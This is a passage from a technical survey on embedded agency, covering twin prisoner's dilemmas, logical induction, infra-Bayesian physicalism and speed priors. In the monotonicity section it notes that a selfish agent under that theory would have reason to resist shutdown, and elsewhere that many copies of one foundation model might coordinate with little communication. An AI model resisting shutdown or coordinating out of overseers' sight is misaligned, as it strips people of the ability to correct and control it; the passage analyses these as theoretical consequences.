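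The figure of $2^{190}$, however, compares the copy with just one alternative. There are about $2^{200}$ possible policies of 200 bits, so the universes in which the other agent has a policy of its own can have a combined weight of up to $2^{200} \times 2^{-400} = 2^{-200}$. The universe with the copy has a weight of $2^{-210}$. Before the agent has seen the other one do anything, it should therefore give the copy a probability of about one in a thousand, which reflects the 10 bits for the pointer. The shared description lets the agent learn quickly. About 10 bits of evidence are enough to make the copy a leading hypothesis, whereas identifying an unrelated 200-bit policy would take about 200.

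On average across universes, weighted by the prior, an agent with linked beliefs predicts at least as well as one that uses the same weights but treats policy and environment as independent. It may learn more slowly in universes where policy and environment are less alike than expected under the prior. Wyeth argues that the difference is limited if the agent has a reflective oracle. A separate mixture over environments can then include the joint mixture's predictions of percepts as one of its hypotheses, and a separate mixture over policies can include the joint mixture's predictions of actions. The separate mixtures and the joint one therefore give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. On this argument, linked beliefs give the agent an initial advantage of a fixed number of bits. That may be negligible over a long life, but it can determine what the agent does in a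 game it plays only once.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs for the agent:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The agent gets 1 more by defecting whatever the twin does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But if the agent is certain that its twin will make the same choice, it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so an agent that conditions on its own action will cooperate.

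We can extend this to an agent that is unsure whether its opponent is a copy. Let $\beta$ be the probability that it is, and let $q$ be the probability that an unrelated opponent would cooperate. The expected payoffs are:

$$\text{cooperate: } 2\beta + 2(1-\beta)q \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 1 + 2(1-\beta)q$$

The terms with $q$ are the same in both, so the agent should cooperate if $\beta$ is above 1/2, no matter how likely an unrelated opponent is to cooperate.

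The paper then considers two identical agents that play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. They start with the same beliefs and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same choice. Each match is evidence that they are copies. Suppose each agent initially assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to the other being a copy, and an unrelated opponent would have an even chance of matching each move. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the other is a copy have risen from 1 : 999 to 1,024 : 999. Both agents cooperate from the eleventh round on.

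This outcome depends on the prior. If the policies that defect forever against a defecting opponent have a combined prior weight above 1/999, the matching moves never become convincing enough, and the agents defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues expect a prior based on description length to give the copy a high initial probability, because a universe with two identical agents has roughly half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity. But as the earlier calculation showed, there are many more ways for the agents to differ. "Always defect" is also a very short policy, which would probably add fewer than 10 bits in most languages. With a 10-bit pointer, the agents might then never cooperate. Whether the copy or "always defect" has the shorter description depends on the reference machine.

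### Embedded equilibria

A Nash equilibrium assumes that when one player considers a different strategy, the other players' strategies stay the same. Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium that drop this assumption. In one of them, the subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs about universes, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.

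An embedded equilibrium requires the agents to know one another's policies and to agree on what would happen if one of them acted differently. The true universe $v$ cannot answer that question for actions that never occur in it, so the definition adds a shared distribution $q$ over the universes that could have existed:

$$p(e \mid h, a) = \begin{cases} v(e \mid h, a) & \text{if } v(h, a) > 0 \\ q(e \mid h, a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

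A set of policies is an embedded equilibrium if each one is a best response to the predictions $p$.

We can let $q$ contain only universes in which both twins cooperate or both defect. If they both cooperate, defection never occurs in the true universe, so $q$ determines what defecting would lead to. Under $q$, if one twin defects, the other does too, and the defector gets 1 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium. If $q$ instead holds the other player's policy fixed, a defector gets 3, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. With a $q$ of this kind, every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium.

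Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games, agents whose priors have a grain of truth will eventually play close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, and close to an embedded equilibrium if they all share the same mixture. These results extend Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to agents that regard their own choices as evidence. They constrain the agents' behavior less than the original theorem does, because $q$ comes from outside the theory and largely determines which outcomes count as equilibria. Meulemans and colleagues also show that in more general settings, where agents must also learn what rewards they will get, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs.

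### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would say that the twins are confusing evidence with influence. One twin's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate, but once the game begins, neither can affect what the other does. Defecting therefore earns a payoff of 3 instead of 2 if the other twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. The agent with two buttons makes the same mistake more plainly, since it prefers the left button only because agents in rewarding worlds tend to press it.

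Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory is correct for an agent separate from the system it is modelling, because its action then comes from outside that system. But an embedded agent's choice is an event in the universe. If the agent treats that choice as an outside intervention, it throws away information about everything connected with the choice, including what its copies will do.

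This reply shows why an embedded agent should use its own choice as evidence when it predicts its twin, but it does not show that the agent should choose an action for the sake of that evidence, which is the claim the causal theorist denies. The twins get 2 each where causal reasoners would get 1, but a causal theorist can answer that each twin would have got 3 by defecting alone. The dispute is about whether an agent with an exact copy could ever have defected alone. The mathematics does not settle this, because anyone who chooses $q$ has already assumed an answer.

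The two theories can also lead to the same behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent with separate beliefs can learn to cooperate with its twin if one of its hypotheses is that the environment copies its actions. It then believes, wrongly, that its cooperation causes the twin's. They consider this hypothesis ad hoc and harder to justify than that of an identical twin. But it is essentially the copying environment that Wyeth and Hutter call the simplest possible, so a prior based on description length should give it considerable weight.

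Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that evidential reasoning can also make a dogmatic prior harder to escape. An agent that treats its actions as evidence may believe that deviating from its policy would by itself show that it lives in a universe with low rewards. It would then avoid deviating even if it knew that the action itself was harmless.

Some philosophers and AI researchers prefer functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure had a different output. This directly implies that twins cooperate, but nobody has satisfactorily defined what would follow if a fixed program had produced a different output. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the question by making the agent uncertain about which program it is running, so that each action is compatible with some of its hypotheses. Wyeth asks what happens when such an agent reads its own source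 code and becomes nearly certain of what it will do. The agent never divides by zero, because every history keeps a positive probability. But its estimates for the other actions come from hypotheses it considers almost impossible, and nobody has worked out whether those estimates would be sensible.

### Foundation models

Meulemans and colleagues see a close parallel with foundation models, the large networks behind systems such as chatbots. Like the mixture over universes, many of these networks learn to predict sequences that contain both observations and an agent's actions. The agents that plan a few steps ahead with a self-model also resemble MuZero, a family of game-playing programs that learn a model of the game and search a limited number of moves ahead. Companies may deploy vast numbers of agents based on the same foundation model, and Meulemans and colleagues suggest that these agents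 could use their similarity to coordinate with very little communication.

So far, this is an analogy. The theoretical agents update exactly on a single unbroken history, while engineers train networks by adjusting parameters on batches of separate episodes. Researchers do not know how to train a network to reliably approximate Bayesian prediction with a preference for short descriptions. A practical system will probably also lack a grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues leave open how much of the theory's benefit would remain.

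They conclude that a trained network can predict another agent in a single pass, without simulating an endless exchange in which each predicts the other. If that prediction is poor, the network may do better by reasoning through a few rounds of "it expects me to expect" before it answers. This reasoning adds computation, which the ideal agent would not need, but no information, since the network observes nothing new.

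## Reasoning about one's own computations

People can change their beliefs just by thinking, for example when they check a sum. An embedded agent also has to revise its beliefs about itself by thinking, because it can have its own source code without immediately knowing what it will output.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) compares two ways of being unsure what a computer will output when we know its program. The computer's input may depend on a coin toss we didn't see, or the computer may be working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, a calculation we haven't done. Thinking longer can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty, which theorists call logical uncertainty.

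### Certainty about every consequence

If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" cannot consistently be true while "the digit is a 7" is false, so the first statement implies the second. An agent that is certain of the first must be equally certain of the second, even if it has calculated nothing. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning requires a probability of zero, so assigning 10% violates the laws of probability in either case.

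The argument also covers the agent's own behaviour. If its program is deterministic and it knows both the program and the input, its output follows from what it knows, so a coherent Bayesian agent is certain of that output. Several writers, among them Ian Hacking in 1967, proposed applying the inequality only after the agent has proved that A implies B. But the agent needs the probability before it has a proof, and this proposal doesn't specify what it should believe then.

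### Prices on sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. The agent publishes a new list of prices every day while a slow deductive process reveals theorems. By day $n$, for instance, the process might have listed everything that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can prove in at most $n$ characters.

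A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day, within a time limit that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The strategy determines how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. It must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price causes only a tiny change in the order.

To value a trader's holdings, we consider every "world", meaning every assignment of true and false to sentences, that fits what deduction has shown so far. Let $T_i$ be the trades of day $i$, including the cash paid or received, and let $W(\cdot)$ be their value in world $W$. The trader exploits the market if the set

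$$\{\,W(T_1 + \cdots + T_n) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ fits what deduction has shown by day } n\,\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Such a trader risks only a limited sum, while its possible gains grow without limit. An agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

Suppose an agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 30, the trader has risked at most $15 and gains 50 cents a day from then on. Traders can also profit from sentences that deduction never settles. Deduction might show that at least one of two sentences is true without proving either. A trader that had bought ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents, would have paid $5 for holdings now worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

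A standard argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Logical induction is a weaker requirement, since it protects the agent only against bets that an efficient program could find.

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* computes such prices. It combines a growing list of traders, each with a budget, into one large trader, and then looks for prices at which the large trader cannot profit. These prices exist because of a fixed point. Suppose each price is raised by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or lowered by the number it would sell, but kept between $0 and $1. The trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem this adjustment leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares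 that cost $0, so it gains nothing in any world. The algorithm finds a close approximation to these prices, which limits the large trader's gain on day $n$ to $2^{-n}$ dollars and keeps its total gain below $1.

### Learning ahead of proof

Suppose a fast program lists theorems that take longer and longer to prove, such as one day for the first, ten for the second and a hundred for the third. A logical inductor's price for the $n$th theorem on day $n$ still approaches $1. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents and start again, with no limit on its profit.

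The same kind of argument gives sensible probabilities when the agent cannot be certain. If no efficient program can predict the digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs approach a total of $1, even while the agent cannot tell which is correct.

A preference for short descriptions also follows from the criterion. For any sentence $\varphi$ that the axioms cannot refute, the price settles at a value $P_\infty(\varphi)$ with

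$$P_\infty(\varphi) \ge C \cdot 2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$$

where $\kappa(\varphi)$ is a version of Kolmogorov complexity and $C$ is a fixed positive constant. A simple trader shows why the price cannot sink to zero. It starts with $1, spends 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 50 cents, spends 25 cents on another when the price drops below 25 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1, but if the price fell towards zero it would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some world that deduction has not ruled out.

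In the limit, these prices can also be used to predict bits. They give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives it, and the regret bound follows from this. The preference for brevity comes from a rule about betting rather than being built in, as it is in Solomonoff's prior. But the result supports Ockham's razor less than it seems to, because it sets only a minimum, $C$ may be tiny, and long sentences can have high prices too.

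### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, such as "the probability of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ is between 0.6 and 0.7". For any series of such sentences that a fast program can list, it learns to give the true ones a probability near 1 and the false ones a probability near 0. The exceptions are sentences where the probability of $\varphi_n$ is extremely close to 0.6 or 0.7, within a margin that shrinks over time.

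This self-knowledge survives the liar paradox. Suppose that for each day there is a sentence that is true exactly if its own price that day is below 80 cents. If the price is below 80 cents, a share is worth $1 and traders buy; otherwise it is worthless and they sell. The price therefore approaches 80 cents, and gets so close that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a brain scanner who asks how likely you are to assign this very claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. Becoming confident in the claim gives you reason to doubt it, and doubting it gives you reason to believe it, so your probability ends up close to 80%. A reflective oracle avoids similar paradoxes by answering at random, but no computer can run one.

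Agents that rely on proof have more trouble trusting themselves. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove the action safe, and it wants to hand over to a successor with the same axioms and rule. The agent would like to argue that the successor's actions will be safe because whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, blocks this argument. If a consistent system that includes arithmetic can prove "if this system proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true", it can already prove $\varphi$. A system that could prove this for every $\varphi$, including "1 + 1 = 3", would therefore prove 1 + 1 = 3. A consistent agent can't prove that the proofs of a successor with the same axioms are always right, so it can fully trust only successors with weaker axioms, and each generation would have to be weaker than the last. This is called the Löbian obstacle.

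A logical inductor can trust its later beliefs because it does not need certainty. Roughly, its probabilities satisfy

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \;\gtrsim\; p$$

A logical inductor gives $\varphi$ a probability of at least 95% on the assumption that it will later give $\varphi$ more than 95%, even if it now gives $\varphi$ a low probability. Its present probability for $\varphi$ also matches the probability it expects, on average, to give $\varphi$ later.

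The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold $p$ with a gradual one, because full trust would be a mistake for paradoxical sentences. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its future price is below 50 cents. The inductor's probability for this sentence is near zero conditional on a future price of exactly 50 cents, which would make the sentence false, but about 50% conditional on a price extremely close to 50 cents.

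The inductor's trust in its axioms is limited in a similar way. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the inductor learns to assign high probability to the statement that no proof of $f(n)$ or fewer symbols derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic. But its probability for the general statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent" never approaches 1. This is an advance on proof alone, but it concerns only the later agent's beliefs. To determine whether its successor will act safely, an agent also needs a theory of how the successor chooses its actions.

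### No promises about any particular day

All these theorems describe what happens eventually. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor, because the criterion ignores any finite number of bad days. No program can compute in general how long the prices will take to become good. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" and offer the algorithm, like Solomonoff's predictor, as an ideal to compare practical methods with.

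The theorems also concern infinite sequences of similar sentences. A robot outside a radioactive room could use them to predict its own choices if it repeatedly faced the same kind of question, but they guarantee nothing about its first visit. A logical inductor also does not choose which questions are worth its computing time, but an agent with a deadline has to make that choice.

### Hypotheses with the gaps left open

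A logical inductor can assign a probability to a sentence about its own program, but the theory of logical induction does not include a physical world in which that program runs. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to connect programs to the physical world. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy described on the AXRP podcast as a way to analyse learning when the true environment may not be among your hypotheses.

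An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in the set, and judges each policy by its highest expected loss under any of them. If all it knows about a coin is that heads has a probability between 40% and 60%, it values a ticket that pays $1 on heads at 40 cents, and one that pays $1 on tails at 40 cents too. Uncertainty without probabilities is known as Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open, which suits an agent too small to describe everything.

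### A lamp and two programs

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) use sets of probability distributions to represent joint beliefs about physics and the outputs of programs. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of "computational universes", each of which lists an output for every program, and let $\Phi$ be the set of possible physical states. A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of distributions over $\Gamma \times \Phi$.

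In a toy world, two programs, A and B, each output 0 or 1. We write 10 for the computational universe in which A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. The physical world is a single lamp, which is lit if A outputs 1 and dark if A outputs 0. The agent knows this rule but has complete Knightian uncertainty about both outputs, so $\Theta$ contains every distribution that obeys the rule.

It seems obvious that this world runs A and need not run B. The bridge transform makes the idea exact. It adds a third item to each pair, a set $\alpha$ of computational universes that the physical facts do not distinguish. If every member of $\alpha$ agrees on a program's output, the world runs that program. An extended distribution $\omega$, over triples $(y, \alpha, x)$ of a computational universe, a set and a physical state, has to meet two conditions. The actual universe $y$ must belong to $\alpha$, and for every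 function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$,

$$\mathrm{pr}\;\chi\;(s \times \mathrm{id})_*\,\omega \;\in\; \Theta$$

Reading from the right, we first replace each $y$ by $s(y)$, leaving $\alpha$ and the physical state unchanged. Next, $\chi$ deletes the cases in which $s(y)$ is outside $\alpha$, and then $\mathrm{pr}$ drops $\alpha$. Deleting cases can leave probabilities that add up to less than one, which the theory permits. The original hypothesis must allow what remains. So if physics does not depend on an output, we can change that output without contradicting the hypothesis.

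Suppose the lamp is lit and the computational universe is 10. Here are four candidates for $\alpha$:

| Set $\alpha$ | Programs the world runs | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A and B | Yes |
| 10, 11 | A only | Yes |
| 10, 00 | B only | No, because the lamp would be lit with A at 0 |
| 10, 11, 00, 01 | Neither | No, for the same reason |

Every allowed set includes A among the running programs. The transform does not determine whether B is running, because a more detailed picture of the world might include something else that depends on B.

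The transform also handles chance. For example, without B, an unreliable lamp might be lit with probability 0.9 if A outputs 1 and with probability 0.2 if A outputs 0. This is equivalent to a lamp that copies A's output with probability 0.7, is lit regardless of A with probability 0.2, and is dark regardless of A with probability 0.1. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the world is not running A is then at most 0.3. In general, this upper limit is one minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart the two distributions over physical states are.

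### Why one distribution is not enough

A reader asked whether ordinary probabilities would be enough. Kosoy replied in the comments on *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that the transform would then degenerate, and more or less every program would always be running.

For example, suppose the agent in the toy world still knows that the lamp is lit and A outputs 1, but gives B a 50% chance of outputting 1. B can be not running only if we can change its output to 1 in every case and stay within the hypothesis. This change would raise the probability that B outputs 1 to 100%, but the hypothesis contains only the distribution with 50%. The transform therefore counts B as running, although the lamp has nothing to do with B. If the hypothesis instead allows any probability from 40% to 60%, the probability that B is not running can be at most 20%. The agent can be certain that B is not running only if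 the hypothesis allows every probability from 0% to 100%.

Kosoy concludes that asking whether the universe is running a program only makes sense if we have Knightian uncertainty about the program's result. An agent likewise needs Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour to compare policies. If it had fixed probabilities for its actions, most policies would contradict its hypotheses.

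Kosoy and Appel discuss an objection to this. If the agent hypothesizes that B outputs 0, B counts as running, so whether a program runs seems to depend on what somebody believes. They reply that the agent is part of the physical universe, and its memory holds B's output once it has learned it. This reply works for outputs the agent has learned but is less convincing for those it merely assumes. They leave a formal treatment of the question open.

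### Finding the agent without a bridge hypothesis

A physicalist agent locates itself by working out which inputs the world runs its source code on. Those inputs are its percepts and past actions, so it does not need a separate bridge hypothesis to connect each theory of physics to its percepts. Kosoy and Appel suspect that such a bridge would take more bits to describe than the laws of physics. Hutter's estimate of the bits needed to locate a person was far lower, but it left out the code that identifies the percepts.

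They also argue that dualistic agents apply description length to the wrong things. "Every camera pixel is black" is a short statement about percepts, so a dualistic agent can add "physics changes once every pixel is black" to any theory with few extra bits. Throwing a towel over the camera would then make the agent unsure about the laws of nature. In a physicalist hypothesis, the same clause would have to describe the camera in terms of physics, which takes many bits.

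Solomonoff's mixture contains every computable predictor, but it would give very little weight to one that reasons like the physicalist agent. Such a program would have to contain the agent's source code, which is long for a capable agent. The physicalist agent avoids this penalty because its source code is given in the theory. That is a reasonable starting point for a program that can use a quine, but part of the agent's advantage then comes from leaving its source code out of the description length.

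### The monotonicity problem

In the toy world, the transform never excludes the possibility that B is running. If an agent judges policies by the worst case and dislikes B running, it must therefore assume that B is running no matter what the agent does, so the dislike cannot affect its choices. The only preferences that can guide such an agent are those under which running more computations is never worse. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle.

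Kosoy illustrates the monotonicity principle with an agent that cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The universe might run neither experience, just one, or both. Under the principle, running neither must be the worst outcome for the agent and running both must be the best, so the agent cannot prefer experiencing nothing to being in the red room.

For a selfish agent, death is then always the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down, and having an extra copy of itself never makes the outcome worse. For an agent that cares about others, the destruction of everything is the worst outcome, and adding a separate world full of misery never makes things worse. But most people can imagine a world worse than nothing. About a year after publication, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to the theory.

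Kosoy and Appel suggested several responses: people might not be perfect physicalists, they might never be certain that death ends their experience, the formalism might be wrong, or we might have to accept the odd consequences. They guessed that an AI with such preferences would still usually do roughly what its user wanted, since it would go wrong mainly when choosing between destruction and something even worse. That is not very reassuring, because a designer would particularly want an AI to get that choice right.

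### The conservative transform

Ogren (2025) presents a repair in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, crediting Kosoy with the mathematics. The new "conservative" bridge transform starts from the extended distributions with as few running programs as possible. In the toy world, it implies that A is running and B is not. An agent can now prefer that B not run. A selfish agent with several copies can also care about all of them, whereas in the original theory only the best-off copy counted.

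The new hypotheses must still satisfy a consistency rule. A hypothesis cannot include the result 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the universe computes 7 × 9. Similarly, if one program's output of 0 or 1 determines whether the universe runs a second program, the universe must run the first program.

The repair has a drawback, which Ogren shows with a single program that outputs 1 or 2 and a world with only one possible physical state. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the conservative transform implies that the program is not running. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program is running. Learning a fact should narrow the agent's beliefs, but here it introduces a possibility the agent had ruled out. The original transform avoids this problem because it allows both possibilities from the start. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair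 in 2021 and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn.

Nobody can yet say how serious the damage is, because the theory lacks the results needed to measure it. Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining hole. Such a theory would include regret bounds for an agent that is still learning which physicalist hypothesis is true. These bounds will also need assumptions about the agent's hardware, such as that its memory is never corrupted.

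### What each approach takes for granted

Logical induction explains how beliefs about a computation can improve before the computation finishes, given a formal language and a supply of theorems, but it leaves out the physical machine doing the thinking. Infra-Bayesian physicalism starts with the agent's source code and a list of programs, and explains what it means for a physical world to run them. It includes little about how an agent should estimate an output it has not had time to compute.

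Logical induction is hard to combine with infra-Bayesian physicalism. A logical inductor gives each possible output a single probability, and if we fed those probabilities into the bridge transform, almost every program would count as running. We could widen each probability into a range, but the width of the ranges would then help determine which programs the universe appears to run, and neither theory has a rule for setting that width.

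## Description length for agents smaller than their world

A physical agent has to finish each prediction in time to use it, with the memory it has. The laws of physics may fit into a short program, but nobody can forecast next week's weather by simulating every particle in the atmosphere. An agent with limited time has to leave such programs off its list of hypotheses even if one of them is true, so the list usually lacks a "grain of truth", meaning that it doesn't include the true hypothesis.

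The regret bound still holds for the hypotheses the agent can run, but Solomonoff's limit on the total prediction error no longer does. Program length also becomes a poor guide to which hypotheses are worth having, because it doesn't measure how long they take to run.

### Charging for running time

In the 1970s Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

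$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| + \log_2 t(p,x) \,\}$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps program $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit.

This exchange rate comes from Levin search, which runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of $|p|$ bits a share $2^{-|p|}$ of the time. A program that needs $t$ steps therefore finishes after about $2^{|p|}\,t$ total steps, whose logarithm is $|p| + \log_2 t$. As *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains, $Kt(x)$ is thus the logarithm of the time the search takes to find $x$, and unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it is computable. According to *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), searching in order of $Kt$ is the fastest way to solve any search problem, up to a constant factor.

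Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, uses coin tosses to turn a similar idea into a prior, called the speed prior. A program starts with an allowance of one step. Whenever it uses up its allowance, a toss either doubles the allowance or ends the run. Another toss supplies each new bit of the program, and reading that bit halves the allowance. Each bit therefore halves the program's probability twice, once because a toss has to produce that bit and once because another toss has to restore the halved allowance. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that a program's weight is about $2^{-2|p|}/t$. They also propose a variant with weight $2^{-|p|}/t$, which matches Levin's measure exactly.

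Suppose two programs both reproduce an agent's percepts. Program A simulates the physics in detail, is 100 bits long, and takes $2^{60}$ steps, or about 37 years at a billion steps per second. Program B uses a rule of thumb, is 110 bits long, and takes $2^{20}$ steps, or about a millisecond at the same speed.

| Prior based on | Program A | Program B | Favoured program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 100 bits | 110 bits | A, by $2^{10}$ to 1 |
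| Length plus log time | 160 bits | 130 bits | B, by $2^{30}$ to 1 |
| Twice the length plus log time (speed prior) | 260 bits | 240 bits | B, by $2^{20}$ to 1 |

If B had 130 bits, the two time-sensitive priors would rank A and B differently. The variant would still favour B, with 150 bits against 160 for A, but the speed prior would favour A, with 260 bits against 280 for B.

Schmidhuber justifies the speed prior by supposing that a machine with limited resources computes our universe, so things that are hard to compute are unlikely to exist. But an agent with a small computer has no reason to think that an equally small one produced its world. A better reason for the agent to penalise slow hypotheses is that it cannot use them, even if they are true.

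The penalty reduces accuracy only slightly when the world is easy to compute. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the percepts and needs $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits. Its weight in the variant prior is $2^{-100}/n^2$, so by the usual two-line proof, the mixture's total log loss is at most $100 + 2\log_2 n$ bits. After a million percept bits, this bound is about 140 bits, compared with 100 without the penalty. Filan and colleagues extend this result to chance processes whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. For the original speed prior, they could prove such a result only for deterministic sequences. Recording coin tosses adds about one bit per toss to the program, and the speed prior counts every bit twice, so the proven bound on the loss keeps growing.

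However, no program can compute either prior in polynomial time. If one could, Putnam's argument would give a quickly computable sequence that the prior always gets wrong, although the prior is supposed to learn all such sequences. So even when the hypotheses are limited to fast programs, the predictor is not among them, because it has to be slower than the sequences it can learn, just as Solomonoff's predictor has to be uncomputable.

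Searching for the programs is even less practical. Levin search takes $2^{100}$ times as long to find a 100-bit program as the program takes to run, and *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* acknowledges that this factor limits the method's use. The choice of reference machine also matters more here because, as *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022) points out, each redundant bit the machine requires doubles the search time. Twenty such bits would add only 20 bits to Solomonoff's regret bound but make the search about a million times slower.

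### Structure and noise for a bounded observer

Under a time penalty, a slow program can still win if it is short enough. Finzi and colleagues set a fixed time limit $T$ instead, and study how the best two-part code divides the data $X$ under that limit:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \text{ within time } T} \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

The program $P$ must be able to calculate the probability of any possible data and generate samples within the time limit. The length of the best program, $|P^*|$, is the *epiplexity* of the data (short for "epistemic complexity"), which measures the structure the observer can learn. The remaining term, the expected length of the data given $P^*$, is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random. For 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the entropy is about 881 bits and the epiplexity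 is only the length of the short program that encodes the bias. A string that repeats 01 has low entropy and low epiplexity.

The division between entropy and epiplexity depends on the observer. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. If a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator, and $Kt$ is only slightly higher because the generator is fast. But an observer who doesn't know the seed cannot feasibly find it. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time observer, the entropy of such an output is close to its full length and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. Like modern cryptography, the proof assumes that such generators exist.

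In this sense, computation can create information. Without time limits, running a program on data can add no more information than the program contains, but here a short program turned 256 random bits into a million.

Computation can also create structure, as an experiment with cellular automata shows. A cellular automaton is a set of cells that all update at once by the same local rule. The experiment used a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depended on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify one. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates from a random starting row. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the result almost perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the data were all entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept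 improving as computing power increased, and the epiplexity was high. The three generating programs are equally short and take the same time to run, so neither length nor running time distinguishes them.

A second experiment with rule 54, which bears on Ockham's razor, compared models that predicted the final row in a single jump with models that worked through the intermediate rows. With limited computing power, the single-jump models gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as they got more power. Finzi and colleagues think they were learning how recurring patterns move and collide. Above a threshold of computing power, the step-by-step models suddenly became better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these models had learned the simple rule itself. Below the threshold, the best available theory was longer than the true law, so an agent in that position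 would predict worse if it insisted on the shortest theory that fits. Finzi and colleagues consider the sudden drop unusual, and expect that more computing power will normally reveal more structure in natural data.

A predictor may also need skills that the process generating the data never used. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first, but the reader has to work backwards from the clues. In one test, a program produced sequences of eight symbols from a table of transition probabilities, and the model was shown only part of the table. The model learned to read the probabilities it was given and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence, which the program never had to do. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

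### When the order of the data matters

An agent with unlimited time needs the same total number of bits to describe both $x$ and $y$ whichever it learns first, by Bayes' theorem. For a bounded agent, the order can matter a great deal. For example, a bounded agent that sees two large prime numbers can easily predict their product, but it may be unable to find the primes if it sees the product first.

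Finzi and colleagues prove that such gaps exist if one-way permutations exist, which are reversible functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. They also prove that a polynomial-time model that predicts the easy direction well cannot satisfy Bayes' theorem. This problem is more basic than the missing grain of truth. A bounded agent can still multiply weights by likelihoods for a list of hypotheses it can run, but in general it cannot have a single set of probabilities that is both accurate and consistent across the two directions.

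Models can also learn more from the harder order. In a test on chess games, some models saw the moves and then the final position, while others saw the final position first and predicted the moves. The second task had higher entropy and epiplexity. After further training, both groups did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the second group was clearly better at judging which player was ahead, and by how much.

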